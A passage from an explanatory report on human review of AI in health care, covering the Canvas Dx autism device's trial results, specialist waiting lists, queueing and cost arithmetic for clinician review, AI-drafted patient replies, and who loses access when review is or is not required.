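4. An algorithm combines the three sets of answers and gives one of three results: positive for autism, negative for autism or indeterminate.

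The analysts, not the AI, watch the videos, and they need at least a master's degree and five years' experience with autistic children. That may change. *Fine-tuning a multimodal large language model for clinician-grade autism behavioral scoring* (Honarmand, Azizian and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model adapted to score short home videos.

In the main trial, Megerian and colleagues compared the device's results with specialists' diagnoses of 425 children in six US states. At least two specialists had to agree on each diagnosis, without knowing the device's result. Another 286 children enrolled but didn't finish, partly because the pandemic closed clinics.

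| Device result | Autism | Another condition, not autism | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 63 | 15 | 0 | 78 |
| Indeterminate | 58 | 206 | 26 | 290 |
| Negative | 1 | 42 | 14 | 57 |

The device gave a definite answer for 135 children in the trial, with a sensitivity of 98.4% and a specificity of 78.9%. It gave no definite answer for the other 68%, including 58 of the 122 with autism, so it identified about half of the autistic children.

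Megerian and colleagues say that without the indeterminate option, sensitivity would fall to 51.6% and specificity to 18.5%. This is a worst case, because it counts every indeterminate result as a mistake. Calling all 290 children with indeterminate results positive would have given a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 18.5%, while calling them all negative would have given a sensitivity of 51.6% and a specificity of 95%. The option is still valuable, because either policy would give many families a wrong answer.

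The table also shows how easily a parent could misread a result given without explanation. Of the 57 children with a "negative for autism" result, which a parent might take as an all-clear, 43 had autism or another developmental or behavioural condition. So did 264 of the 290 children with an "indeterminate" result, which a parent might think told them nothing. About one in five positive results was wrong about autism, though all 15 of those children had something else that might need attention. A clinician adds little by only passing on the result, but may prevent a missed language disorder by explaining what else to look for.

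These figures apply to children whom someone was already worried about. If any parent could use the device, false alarms could outnumber real cases. None of the 40 children without a condition tested positive in the trial, but with so few children the true false-positive rate could be as high as 7%. About one in 31 American eight-year-olds has an autism diagnosis, so 1,000 children from the general population would include about 32 who are autistic. At the trial's rate, the device would identify about 17 of them, and it could wrongly flag as many as 70 other children. This risk is a good reason to require a clinician's prescription, or at least a specific concern.

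Later studies report fewer indeterminate results. Results were indeterminate for 47.5% of 80 children in Missouri in Salomon's study, and for 21% of 28 children at a specialist clinic in Washington in Resnik, Lane and Turnacioglu (2026), *Integration of an FDA-Authorized Digital Autism Diagnostic Tool*. Cognoa has adjusted the device's cut-offs since the trial, and the 2025 clearance lets it retrain the algorithm under a plan agreed in advance. But 60% of the children in Missouri and 68% of those in Washington were autistic, compared with 29% in the trial, which may explain part of the difference.

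Newer reports also divide indeterminate results into low, moderate and high likelihood of autism. In the data Cognoa used to set these categories, 5%, 25% and 35% of the children in them, respectively, had autism. Most children in the "high" category therefore did not have autism, which few parents would guess from the label.

EarliPoint, another prescription aid, tracks a child's eye movements. Innolitics' *EarliPoint Assessment* reports a sensitivity of 80.2% and a specificity of 81.3% for children aged 16 to 95 months. Innolitics' *EarliPoint System* describes an earlier clearance that covered only children up to 30 months. Duke University (2026) is developing a tool that estimates the likelihood of autism from a child's existing medical record. Its researchers asked clinicians and caregivers how they would want to see the results, and identified the 18- and 24-month check-ups as times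 when such a tool could help, which would mean a clinician is present when the parent hears the estimate.

### How long families wait for a specialist

In England, 294,792 people of all ages had an open referral for suspected autism in June 2026, 15% more than a year earlier, according to the National Autistic Society's *Autism assessment waiting times* (2026). About nine in ten had waited longer than the 13 weeks that NICE recommends, and the average wait was as long as three years in some areas. The charity's *Autism assessment waiting times November 2025* (2025) put the national average at over 16 months. Figures from NHS England (2026) measure the time from referral to first contact with the service, so a diagnosis can take longer.

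Child of the North, a research partnership, reported in 2024 that the number of children waiting for an autism assessment in England was about four times what it was before the pandemic (306% higher). One health board in north Wales had 6,920 under-18s waiting for an assessment for autism, ADHD or similar conditions at the end of March 2026 (Evans, 2026, *Betsi is worst Welsh health board for children's neurodevelopment waiting lists*).

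American families also face long waits. The Washington clinic had a wait of more than 12 months when Resnik and colleagues did their study in 2025. At Missouri's specialist centres, the median wait for a first appointment rose from 143 days in 2022 to 217 in 2023 for children under five, and from 221 days to 306 for older children.

### Can AI in primary care shorten the wait?

The most direct evidence comes from Missouri, where seven primary care doctors used Canvas Dx to help assess the 80 children in Salomon's study. Children with autism got their diagnosis an average of 39 days after enrolling, while the typical wait for a first appointment at the state's specialist centres was 180 to 264 days, depending on the child's age. The doctors gave all 80 families a definite answer, even when the device result was indeterminate. Families also travelled about 45 miles less to an appointment.

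Five months or more is a long time for a two-year-old, but it's unclear how much of that saving came from the AI. The doctors were already trained to diagnose autism and had been doing so without specialists, using a 20-minute structured observation that Canvas Dx replaced in the study. No comparison group kept using the old method. HealthDay (2023) reports that in an Indiana study, primary care clinicians with special training diagnosed autism accurately in most cases. The Missouri children may have got a quick answer mainly because a trained doctor nearby could see them. Only three of the seven doctors agreed that the device saved them time overall, and two disagreed.

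The comparison may also make the new arrangement look better than it is. The researchers measured time from when a child enrolled in the study, so they left out any earlier wait to see the doctor. Cognoa paid for the study and employs some of its authors, although an independent third party analysed the data.

In Missouri, the device agreed with the doctor in all 42 cases where it gave a definite answer, but the doctors saw its result before they decided, which could have influenced them. Only two of those 42 results were negative. The doctors concluded that 32 children were not autistic, and the device had given no definite answer for 30 of them. The device therefore helped the doctors confirm autism but rarely helped them rule it out. Four of the seven doctors were unlikely to recommend the device in place of further observation when its result was indeterminate.

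The specialists in Washington also knew the device's results, and agreed with 20 of the 22 definite results. One specialist said the device confirmed their impression without necessarily changing the diagnosis, and might be more useful to less specialised clinicians. That is plausible, but to test it, researchers would need to randomly assign trained primary care doctors to work with or without the device.

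A faster diagnosis may not bring help sooner. American children insured through Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, wait another 201 days for help after diagnosis, according to *Medicaid kids with autism are diagnosed at 5* (Wall, 2026), an opinion article co-written by one of the Canvas Dx trial's authors. The English review calls for support based on a child's needs before, during and after an assessment, rather than only after a diagnosis.

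This would also make it easier to decide what parents can safely see. Leila could get suggestions for playing with Sami right away, without a specialist approving each one, but any statement about autism would come from a clinician who had met him. A dull suggestion about toy trains does little harm as long as the same message tells her to have him assessed.

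## What does review cost in time, money and waiting?

Families like Leila's wait because there aren't enough specialists to see all the children who need one. But a review step can also cause long waits even when the reviewer is fast enough to keep up on average, because cases arrive at uneven intervals.

### How a queue forms

Suppose one doctor reviews AI answers at an average rate of 10 an hour, or six minutes each. If cases arrive at random, the average time from a case's arrival to the doctor's decision is

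Time to clear a case = 1/(10 − arrivals per hour) hours

| Cases arriving per hour | Share of time the doctor is busy | Average time to clear a case |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 19% | 7 minutes |
| 5 | 50% | 12 minutes |
| 8 | 80% | 30 minutes |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 hours |
| 10 or more | 100% | The queue keeps growing |

When a doctor's load rises from 8 to 9.5 cases an hour, the work grows by 19% but patients wait four times as long. The doctor still has a few free minutes in an average hour, but can't use a quiet ten minutes in the morning to review cases that arrive in an afternoon rush.

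If a rule sends the doctor only a fifth of the 9.5 hourly cases, or 1.9 an hour, the average time falls to about 7 minutes, including six for the review itself. Hiring a second doctor to share all 9.5 cases would cut it to about 8 minutes but double the salary cost.

The doctor could also review every case but take the flagged fifth first. If the doctor drops other work whenever a flagged case arrives, flagged cases again take about 7 minutes, but the rest take almost two and a half hours, and the overall average is still two hours. In *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*, Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues (2025) found the same trade-off when they modelled a radiologist's queue of brain scans. Patients with the conditions the AI looked for waited less, but patients with other urgent conditions could wait substantially longer.

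The formula assumes that a single reviewer never takes a break or speeds up under pressure, that cases arrive independently at a steady average rate, and that nobody gives up waiting. It also assumes many short reviews and a few long ones. If every review took exactly six minutes, the average at 9.5 cases an hour would be about one hour instead of two. Bursts of cases would make it longer, and so would harder cases, which a rule based on risk tends to select. If each case in the flagged fifth took 12 minutes to review, the average would be 19 minutes instead of 7. The formula also leaves out the hours when nobody is reviewing, such as those between Sunday evening and Monday, when Ruth's question waits however short the queue is.

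Errors that a reviewer misses can create extra work later. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, give an example in which a task takes an hour by hand. With AI, checking a draft takes half an hour, but 15% of drafts contain an error that the reviewer misses and that takes more than two hours to repair. The average time per task falls to 51 minutes. Yet if a task arrives every two hours, the average wait before anyone starts on it rises from 33 to 42 minutes, because the occasional long repair delays the tasks behind it. In this example, AI shortens that wait only if more than about three tasks arrive every four hours.

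### Checking a draft or writing a reply

These calculations assume how long a review takes. Several hospitals have measured this for AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, and most found that the drafts saved little or no time.

*AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) analysed 10,679 replies by 122 primary care doctors in San Diego, 52 of whom received drafts. The drafts led doctors to spend about 22% longer reading before they started a reply. The time they spent on the reply itself did not change significantly, and the replies were 18% longer.

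*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern at a Dutch hospital. The figures are medians, so the parts don't add up to the totals.

| | Blank reply | Kept at least a tenth of the draft | Kept less than a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before starting the reply | 34 seconds | 53 seconds | 54 seconds |
| Writing or editing | 88 seconds | 74 seconds | 100 seconds |
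| Total | 157 seconds | 153 seconds | 171 seconds |

A useful draft saved some typing, but the extra reading took up nearly all the time saved. Only a quarter of replies kept at least a tenth of the draft. The doctors also chose when to use a draft, probably when it suited the message, so the comparison may overstate how much the drafts helped.

In a New York health system, the median response took 331 seconds with a draft and 355 without, according to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*. But staff used only 19.4% of the drafts they saw. If these medians were also the averages, six seconds spent glancing at each unused draft would cancel the time saved. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that the system also produced drafts for the 80% of messages that never got a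 reply.

Checking an AI draft can take a doctor as long as writing a reply. The draft saves some typing, but a reply is only a few sentences long, and the doctor still has to read the message, decide what to say and then compare the draft with that decision. The Dartmouth team that compared AI drafts with real replies also warned of this but has yet to measure editing time, according to Patient Care Online.

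The largest time saving comes from an experiment in which nine Indian eye doctors answered 144 questions about cataract surgery (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025, *Editing with AI*). The doctors took an average of 52 seconds to write an answer and 28 seconds to review an AI draft, but 50 seconds when they changed the draft. They left 76% of drafts unchanged, which implies that they spent about 21 seconds on each of those. Nearly all of the saving therefore came from the drafts they left unchanged.

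Some of those drafts were presumably fine. Other doctors, who didn't know how each answer had been written, rated the reviewed drafts as more accurate and less harmful than the answers written from scratch. But one doctor kept a draft's advice to wait one week before washing the hair, although he would have said two, because it was "not completely wrong". If doctors save time by letting such differences pass, review is faster partly because it is less thorough.

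AI seems to save more time on clinical notes. *Application of artificial intelligence tools and clinical documentation burden* pooled 17 studies that counted the time for review and editing, and found a significant reduction overall. However, the results varied widely, and there were signs that small studies without a saving had gone unpublished. A note takes longer to write than a two-sentence reply, and a doctor who was at the visit can check much of it from memory. Reviewing g-AMIE's cases also took about 40% less time than a full consultation, probably because the AI had already taken the history.

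Drafts can also make work less tiring without making it faster. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies. In one of them, clinicians reported less exhaustion but spent as long on messages as before, so the drafts would not shorten the queue.

### When approval is the bottleneck

These message studies used older models, and better drafts should need less editing. That may not save much time if the doctor still has to check everything. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* that with AI drafting tools, approval often replaces writing as the bottleneck.

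One system drafts reports for patients with conditions such as high blood pressure and diabetes, using medication lists, readings from home devices and a short conversation with the patient. To make checking easier, it puts each section of text beside a chart of the relevant data on a single page. Three doctors reviewed 24 reports and changed an estimated 8.3% of the content. They found no safety-critical problems and rated the drafts about as good as their own reports. Their own reports normally take at least 15 minutes each, but the doctors did not feel that using the drafts had saved time.

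Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the doctors' responsibility for the result. A doctor who doesn't know which 8% needs changing has to check everything, so the work depends more on the length of the report than on the number of errors. The explanation is plausible, but the study was tiny, most of its cases were urgent, and the doctors rated the time saved instead of measuring it. Doctors may also get faster as they learn where a system tends to go wrong.

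### Cost per case and cost per error avoided

If a doctor costs $100 an hour and reviews 10 cases an hour, each review costs $10. Whether that is good value depends on how many errors the review removes. The table uses the earlier example of a reviewer who corrects half of the AI's wrong answers and changes 5% of its right answers to wrong ones.

| AI's error rate and cases reviewed | Cost per 1,000 answers | Change in errors | Cost per error avoided |
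|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, all cases | $10,000 | 60 fewer | $167 |
| 10%, all cases | $10,000 | 5 fewer | $2,000 |
| 4%, all cases | $10,000 | 28 more | None avoided |
| 4%, only the flagged fifth | $2,000 | About 8 fewer | $263 |

Each review costs the same in every row of the table, but as the AI improves, the cost per avoided error rises until review adds errors instead of preventing them. A clinic might pay $2,000 to avoid a missed case of Lyme disease but not to avoid a needless phone call. The table also leaves out the later costs of errors, including the appointments and tests that follow false alarms.

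### False alarms in screening budgets

False alarms largely explain an early result from Singapore. *Artificial intelligence for teleophthalmology-based diabetic retinopathy screening in a national programme* (Xie, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) compared three ways of reading eye photographs, using data from 39,006 patients with diabetes. In the mixed arrangement, a person checked only the photographs the AI had flagged. The specificity figures come from *Health Economic Considerations for the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* (Leigh, Drinkwater and colleagues, 2025).

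| | Cost per patient per year | Specificity | False alarms per 1,000 healthy patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human readers | $77 | 99.2% | 8 |
| AI only | $66 | 81.8% | 182 |
| AI, then a human for flagged cases | $62 | 99.6% | 4 |

Paying someone to recheck the photographs the AI flagged cost less than sending all those patients to a specialist. But the study used the same sensitivity for all three arrangements and left out later treatment costs, so we can learn little from it about the cost of missed disease. AI-only reading could also become the cheapest option if the AI raised fewer false alarms.

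Studies that follow patients for longer can favour a different balance between missed cases and false alarms. Leigh and colleagues describe a 30-year Chinese model in which an AI with a specificity of only 80.3% was the best value because it missed fewer patients than a more accurate alternative. They also cite early evidence that patients are more likely to see an eye specialist if they get the AI's result on the spot. Waiting for a human reader may reduce that benefit, and most of the 18 cost studies they reviewed ignored this.

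Cost studies of breast screening disagree about AI-only reading. *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection* models the UK programme and estimates lifetime costs and health gains per woman, compared with reading by two humans. It measures health in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year in full health.

| | Change in cost | Health gained |
|---|---|---|
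| AI only | £160 less | 0.00009 QALYs |
| One human reader and AI | £31 less | 0.00019 QALYs |
| Two human readers and AI | £73 more | 0.00023 QALYs |

Keeping one human reader costs £129 more per woman than AI-only reading and adds 0.0001 QALYs, a little under an hour of healthy life. That is roughly £1.3 million per QALY, compared with the study's £20,000 threshold for good value. But the health differences are so small that a slight change in the AI's assumed accuracy could reverse them.

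In *Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore*, AI-only reading cost 1.35 million Singapore dollars more than two human readers. It reduced missed cancers from 144 to 85, at an extra cost of about 23,000 dollars for each one avoided, but produced 4,097 false positives. Human readers assisted by AI were the best value in that model.

Recalls can use up the time that a programme saves on reading. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* estimates that if the recall rate rose from 3.2% to 5.5%, radiologists' work would rise from 6.2 to 10.8 person-years. That increase is larger than the estimated saving from replacing one of two readers with AI. In MASAI, recalls did not use up the saving, because reading fell by 44% with almost no extra false positives.

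The price of AI software can cancel out what it saves on human review. *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness* estimates that using AI to screen 1,000 women from age 40 to 74 would save €20,703 on human reading, but the AI licence would cost €20,840. The programme would still save about €59,000 in total because earlier detection would make cancer treatment cheaper. A hospital that buys AI mainly to cut reading costs could therefore fail to cut them, even if the AI is worth having.

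### When managers count on the savings

Suppose a doctor reviews 10 cases an hour, and a manager schedules 15 because they expect AI drafts to speed up the reviews. If a proper check still takes six minutes, the queue grows by five cases an hour, and 40 patients are waiting at the end of an eight-hour shift. The doctor can work late, leave those patients waiting, or prevent the backlog by cutting each check to four minutes.

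Shorter checks catch fewer errors. Bartolucci and Vivo assume that each extra minute of review catches a fixed share of the remaining errors, so if six minutes catch half of the errors, four minutes catch 37% and two minutes catch 21%. Shorter checks also eliminate the queue, so a manager who tracks only waiting times will see an improvement even as the review becomes a formality.

Every minute a doctor spends on one draft delays all the patients behind it, so when the queue grows, even doctors who use their time sensibly may let riskier drafts through unchecked. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's examples, the best policy is at first to check any draft with more than an 11% chance of error. When risky drafts become more common, the queue lengthens and the threshold rises to 33%. This result is theoretical. Doctors who fear blame may keep checking everything, as the three doctors in Zhang and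 colleagues' study did, and patients would then wait longer.

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proposes limiting reviewers' work in each period to what they have time to do properly. In the example, the doctor would still review 10 cases an hour at six minutes each. The service would have to decide openly whether the other five should wait, go to another reviewer or go out unchecked.

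## Who loses access when review is required, and who when it is not?

When reviewers can't check every case, people who already get less care are often the ones who go without review or without any answer. If a service requires review where there are few reviewers, many patients may wait or get nothing. A company may sell review as an extra, so people who can't pay get only the AI's answer. A health system may also give poorer patients AI advice that a doctor approves remotely, while other patients see a doctor.

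### Too few reviewers: eye screening in Tanzania

Most of the world's roughly 233,000 ophthalmologists work in high-income countries, while about 80% of people with diabetes live elsewhere, according to Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*. *Implementing an artificial intelligence system into a diabetic eye screening programme* (Cleland, Makupa and colleagues, 2024) reports that Tanzania has 0.8 ophthalmologists per million people, compared with 31.7 worldwide. Ophthalmologists or trained graders read the retinal photographs from the country's five screening programmes. There are so few of them that some areas have little or no screening, and patients in other areas get their results a few weeks late. Only about 40% of patients who may have sight-threatening disease then go to a clinic.

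A randomised trial with 2,378 people at 24 Tanzanian hospitals compared AI with human reading of images to detect diabetic retinopathy. Half the participants got the AI's result and face-to-face counselling on the spot. For the others, a healthcare worker at a nearby hospital read the images, and staff phoned with the result weeks later. Among patients who needed a referral, 35.9% of the AI group attended a specialist clinic within eight weeks, compared with 18.2% of the other group, according to the International Centre for Eye Health's *Artificial Intelligence for DR detection in LMICs*. Those who attended did so after an average of 10.9 days in the AI group and 36.9 days in the other group.

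Nearly two-thirds of the AI group still didn't attend in time, and attending doesn't guarantee that a patient's sight is saved. The centre also thinks in-person counselling may explain part of the difference. But staff can't counsel a patient about a result until they have it, so waiting for a human reader makes this counselling harder to provide.

Removing the reader also had drawbacks. Most of the people screened are over 50, and the AI doesn't refer patients with glaucoma, which a human reader would usually notice. Cleland and colleagues therefore doubt that the programme can be fully automated until the software detects other eye diseases. The programme's medical photographer, who learned to use the AI in under an hour, now also has to explain results and answer patients' questions.

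### When the doctor costs extra

Counsel Health, an American service, offers its AI chat for free and charges $29 for a visit with a doctor, or $199 a year for unlimited visits. The annual plan is cheaper for patients who need seven or more visits a year. Doctronic charges $39 a visit and also accepts insurance, which doesn't help uninsured patients.

If Counsel's chatbot recommends a physician, the user can pay the $29 to schedule a visit, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Counsel Health expands primary AI care model to include lifestyle, chronic conditions* (2026). Many people can easily afford that, but in the Gallup survey, about a third of recent users in the poorest households had used AI because they couldn't pay for a visit. These users may learn from the chatbot that they need a doctor and still be unable to see one.

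The free chat takes nothing away from poorer patients, but they are more likely to be left with its errors. Suppose 40% of better-off users with a wrong answer pay for a doctor, compared with 10% of poorer users, and doctors correct half of the errors they see. Then 80% of the errors remain among better-off users and 95% among poorer users. The gap is smaller than the difference in spending suggests because most people with a wrong answer, whatever their income, don't know they need a doctor.

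Paying for better tools could also get patients more attention from clinicians. Xie and colleagues list unequal access to premium AI and monitoring devices as a risk, and suggest measuring whether clinicians give more time and follow-up to patients who bring an AI summary to their appointment. They propose collecting this data but do not yet report a finding.

### Akido's street medicine

Akido, a Los Angeles company, runs clinics and sends teams to homeless encampments. *Can AI Help Make Homeless Californians Healthier?* (Kendall, 2026) describes how these teams use the company's AI, ScopeAI. An outreach worker without medical training interviews the patient while ScopeAI listens and suggests questions. ScopeAI then proposes diagnoses, tests and prescriptions. A doctor reviews these remotely, usually the same day, and approves them, changes them or arranges to see the patient. Medi-Cal,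 California's public insurance for people on low incomes, pays for the care.

Fierce Healthcare's *Akido Labs, partners launch AI-powered street medicine program in Bay Area* says that the workers are trained medical assistants or community health workers and that a provider reviews every AI recommendation. By January 2026, Akido's teams had seen more than 5,000 patients in Los Angeles County encampments using ScopeAI. *Akido Unveils First AI-Native Health System Powered by ScopeAI* (Pennic, 2026) reports that in July the company announced it was expanding the technology across 100 clinics, virtual care and field services with a total of one million patients, so the AI is not only for homeless people.

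This review is mandatory, but it could still be superficial. That depends on how long the doctors spend on each case, how often they change the AI's suggestions and how often they decide to see the patient. The number of clinics doesn't measure any of these.

In a demonstration for Kendall, an imaginary 56-year-old woman had trouble breathing. ScopeAI suggested a diagnosis of chronic lung disease, along with a chest X-ray, a breathing test and an inhaler. But heart failure can also cause breathlessness. A doctor in the room could check for it by listening to her chest and looking for swelling in her legs, while a remote doctor has to rely on what the worker and the software recorded. The doctors who reviewed g-AMIE's notes also couldn't examine the patients themselves.

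Many of these patients would otherwise see no doctor. Steve Good, who heads an organisation that runs shelters in San Francisco and works with Akido, told Kendall that some people there haven't seen one for years. Most providers can't afford to keep sending physicians from tent to tent, according to an interview in Healthcare Innovation's *A Growing Akido Calls Itself First AI-Native Health System in US*. So remote review is probably a large improvement for a woman in an encampment, even if it is worse than what an insured patient gets.

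Remote approval could go from a stopgap to the permanent standard for poor people. A supporter of the Bay Area programme, quoted by Fierce Healthcare, pointed to "unprecedented cuts to Medicaid and Medicare". If insurers and governments start treating remote approval as equal to a visit, they will have less reason to pay for visits. Outsiders could better judge this risk if Akido published how often doctors see patients in person, with separate figures for encampments and ordinary clinics.

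### One thousand people and three arrangements

Suppose 1,000 people each have a health question. Reviewers have time to check answers for only 300 of them, and 4% of the reviewed answers are wrong. The AI alone could answer everyone, but 8% of its answers would be wrong.

| | Right answers | Wrong answers | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review required | 288 | 12 | 700 |
| AI-only operation | 920 | 80 | 0 |
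| Review for 300, AI only for 700 | 932 | 68 | 0 |

AI-only operation gives 632 more right answers and 68 more wrong ones than required review. It does more good overall unless a wrong answer does more than about 9.3 times (632/68) as much harm as a right answer does good. That ratio is probably well below 9.3 for advice about a mild rash, but it could be higher for advice about a blood thinner.

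The 300 people who would have had a reviewer are worse off under AI-only operation, because they get 24 wrong answers instead of 12. All of the overall gain goes to the other 700. Keeping reviewers for these 300 and letting the AI answer the rest is better than AI-only operation on both counts, but it creates two standards of care. If the 300 are the people who can pay, this is the same inequality that paid review produces.

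The AI's errors may also be concentrated in one group. Suppose it is wrong 20% of the time for 200 of the people, perhaps because it learned from few patients like them, and 5% of the time for the other 800. The average is still 8%. If a wrong answer does six times as much harm as a right one does good, AI-only operation scores 920 − (6 × 80) = 440, about twice the score for required review, which is 288 − (6 × 12) = 216. But the 200 people in the first group get 160 right answers and 40 wrong ones, which scores 160 − (6 × 40) = −80, so as a group they would be better off with no answer.

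The total number of wrong answers therefore depends heavily on who gets the 300 reviews. If reviewed answers are wrong 4% of the time in both groups, reviewing all 200 people in the badly served group and 100 of the others leaves 47 wrong answers. Giving all 300 reviews to the well-served group leaves 77, barely fewer than with no review.

The example also assumes that the 700 people without a reviewer have no other source of care. Some would eventually have seen a doctor, and a wrong answer could keep them from going. A right answer may also do no good if the patient can't act on it, such as when they are told to see an eye specialist but can't get to one.

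### Does an immediate result bring people into care?

*Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024) reports the ACCESS trial of AI-only eye screening. The participants were aged 8 to 21 and had diabetes, and 47% had Medicaid. One group had an AI eye exam at their diabetes clinic. The other got a referral to an eye care provider and a scripted explanation of why the exam matters. All 81 people in the AI group completed an exam, compared with 18 of 82 in the referral group within six months.

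The AI flagged 25 of the 81, and 16 of those (64%) saw an eye care provider within six months. Wolf and colleagues compare this with the 22% in the referral group who did so, but the people the AI flagged had just learned that something might be wrong. The 22% covers everyone with a referral, and none of the 18 who went had the disease.

Overall, about 20% of the AI group and 22% of the referral group saw an eye care provider. The AI didn't increase visits, but it directed them to people who were more likely to need one. But based on a retina specialist's review of the images, the AI had a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 78.9%, which implies that about 15 of the 25 people it flagged did not have the disease.

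The exam took place during a visit the patients were already making, so the 100% completion rate also doesn't show what effect removing the reviewer had. A clinic could take the same photographs and send them to a human reader. Wolf and colleagues call for future studies to compare the two approaches.

In a trial in Rwanda by Mathenge and colleagues, an AI read every patient's retinal photographs. The researchers randomly assigned the patients it flagged to get the result at once or to wait three to five days for a human reading. *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways* (Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues, 2026) reports that 51.5% of those who got the result at once attended their referral, compared with 39.6% of those who waited. Waiting for a human reader seems to have reduced attendance by about 12 percentage points, although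 the difference was only just statistically significant.

Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues pooled six studies and found that patients were 1.89 times as likely to take up a referral after AI screening, with a plausible range from 1.18 to 3.03. Uptake rose by 37 to 42 percentage points where AI replaced referring everyone with diabetes, and by 12 to 24 points where it replaced human reading. Some programmes also added phone calls or text reminders. A health service that already gives quick results and reminds its patients should expect a smaller benefit from dropping human readers.

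Increasing follow-up doesn't necessarily make it more equal. In the Rwandan trial, men had about twice women's odds of attending, according to *Eye care interventions that reduce access inequities*. In ACCESS, the patients who didn't follow up after an abnormal result were more often Black or on Medicaid, though the numbers were too small to be reliable. Patients who get an instant result may still lack transport or time off work.

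The best evidence of narrower gaps in access comes from Johns Hopkins Medicine, an American health system. *Autonomous artificial intelligence for diabetic eye disease increases access and health equity* (Huang, Channa and colleagues, 2024) compared clinics that introduced AI-only eye exams between 2019 and 2021 with clinics that didn't. The share of patients tested each year rose by 7.6 percentage points more at the AI clinics than at the others. At the AI clinics, it rose by 12.2 points among Black patients and 13.7 points among Medicaid patients, while both groups' rates fell slightly at the other clinics.

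At the AI clinics, the gap between patients with Medicaid and those with military insurance fell from 32.9 points to 21.1. This is more informative than the result Huang and colleagues highlight, a drop from 15.6 points to 3.5 in the gap between Asian and Black patients, because there were only about 200 Asian patients, and Black and white patients had started with almost the same rate. Patients who didn't speak English gained only 2.8 points, although there were too few of them for a precise estimate. The clinics weren't randomly assigned, the pandemic disrupted care during those years, and the study measured testing rather than treatment.

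Less evidence comes from poorer countries, where the shortage of reviewers is worst. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* (Rahmati, Smith and colleagues, 2025) pooled six studies, five of them American. It also cites screening adherence of 66.9% in high-income countries and 39.3% in low- and middle-income ones.

AI screening is already widespread in some of these places. One system has screened more than 600,000 patients in Tamil Nadu, India, including some in remote areas, according to *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*. AI screening could also make better use of scarce specialists. It raised the productivity of specialist clinics in a trial in Bangladesh, as Abramoff, Whitestone and colleagues (2023) report in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity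 in a cluster-randomized trial*.

### Who is missing from the safety evidence

A service must know which patients the AI is least accurate for before it can send reviewers to them. But studies often leave out the people who would depend most on an unreviewed AI.

AMIE's clinic study accepted only established patients whose medical record listed English as their primary language, who had signed up for the clinic's online portal, and who could use a device other than a phone. The clinic had 1,452 urgent care visits during the study, and 100 patients completed a conversation with AMIE. Brodeur and colleagues report that people over 60 made more than half of all the visits, while 51% of the study's participants were under 50. The study was less narrow by race, since about a quarter of the participants were Black. Someone in an encampment with only a phone couldn't have taken part, and neither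 could a patient whose main language was Spanish. The absence of safety stops in the study is therefore weak evidence about safety for the patients Akido's teams meet.

The MASAI trial excluded none of the women who came for screening at its four sites, but it didn't record their race or ethnicity, according to AJMC's *AI-Supported Mammography Caught More Cancers During Screening* (2026). If the AI gave misleadingly low scores to women from one ethnic group, more of them would have had their mammograms read by only one radiologist, and nobody could tell from the published results. Fourteen of the trial's 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience, which a programme short of staff may not be able to match.

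In 2024 no licensed AI for diabetic eye screening had been trained on African data. For use in Tanzania, Cleland and colleagues chose a system that had done well in a study in neighbouring Zambia and could run without the internet. Tanzania had no process for approving such devices, so they relied on foreign approvals. Health services in this position need independent tests on their own patients. The International Centre for Eye Health's *Comparing AI Models for Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* (2026) describes one such test, which compared four commercial systems on the same Tanzanian images, and describes such evidence as rare. *Effectiveness of AI-Based Tools in Detecting Diabetic Retinopathy* found only six accuracy studies from low- and middle-income countries, and their data were too incomplete to pool.

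### Do reviewers correct uneven errors or repeat them?

Review can narrow a gap in accuracy between two groups if reviewers are equally good with both. Suppose the AI is wrong for 10% of one group and 20% of the other. The reviewer from the earlier examples, who corrects half of the wrong answers and makes 5% of the right ones wrong, would reduce these rates to 9.5% and 14%, so the gap would shrink from 10 percentage points to 4.5.

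But reviewers may have the same blind spots as the AI. If the reviewer catches only 20% of the errors in the second group, that group's error rate stays at 20%, and the gap grows slightly to 10.5 points. This could happen with skin cancer if a dermatologist has seen as few cancers on dark skin as the AI has. The NHS's extra check for patients with black or brown skin protects them only if the dermatologists are good at spotting the cancers that DERM misses.

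The closest evidence is the experiment with 457 clinicians and deliberately biased models, which suggests that reviewers can repeat an AI's bias even when evidence of the bias is on the screen. To check whether its own reviewers do this, a service would have to calculate their catch rate and wrong-change rate separately for each group of patients, because the average across all patients could be good even if review did nothing for the group that needed it most.

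## What does the law require, and who answers for a mistake?

The law may require a service to have professionals review its AI health advice. In the United States, this requirement comes mostly from licensing rules for doctors and other professionals, and a few states have added laws about AI. The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems, but it doesn't require anyone to check each answer. The law is much less clear about who should pay when a reviewed answer harms a patient.

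### What the AI Act asks of makers and hospitals

The AI Act puts its strictest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. These generally include AI that counts as a medical device, according to *Liability and Standard of Care in AI-Driven Psychiatric Practice* (Madeira, Águas and colleagues, 2026).

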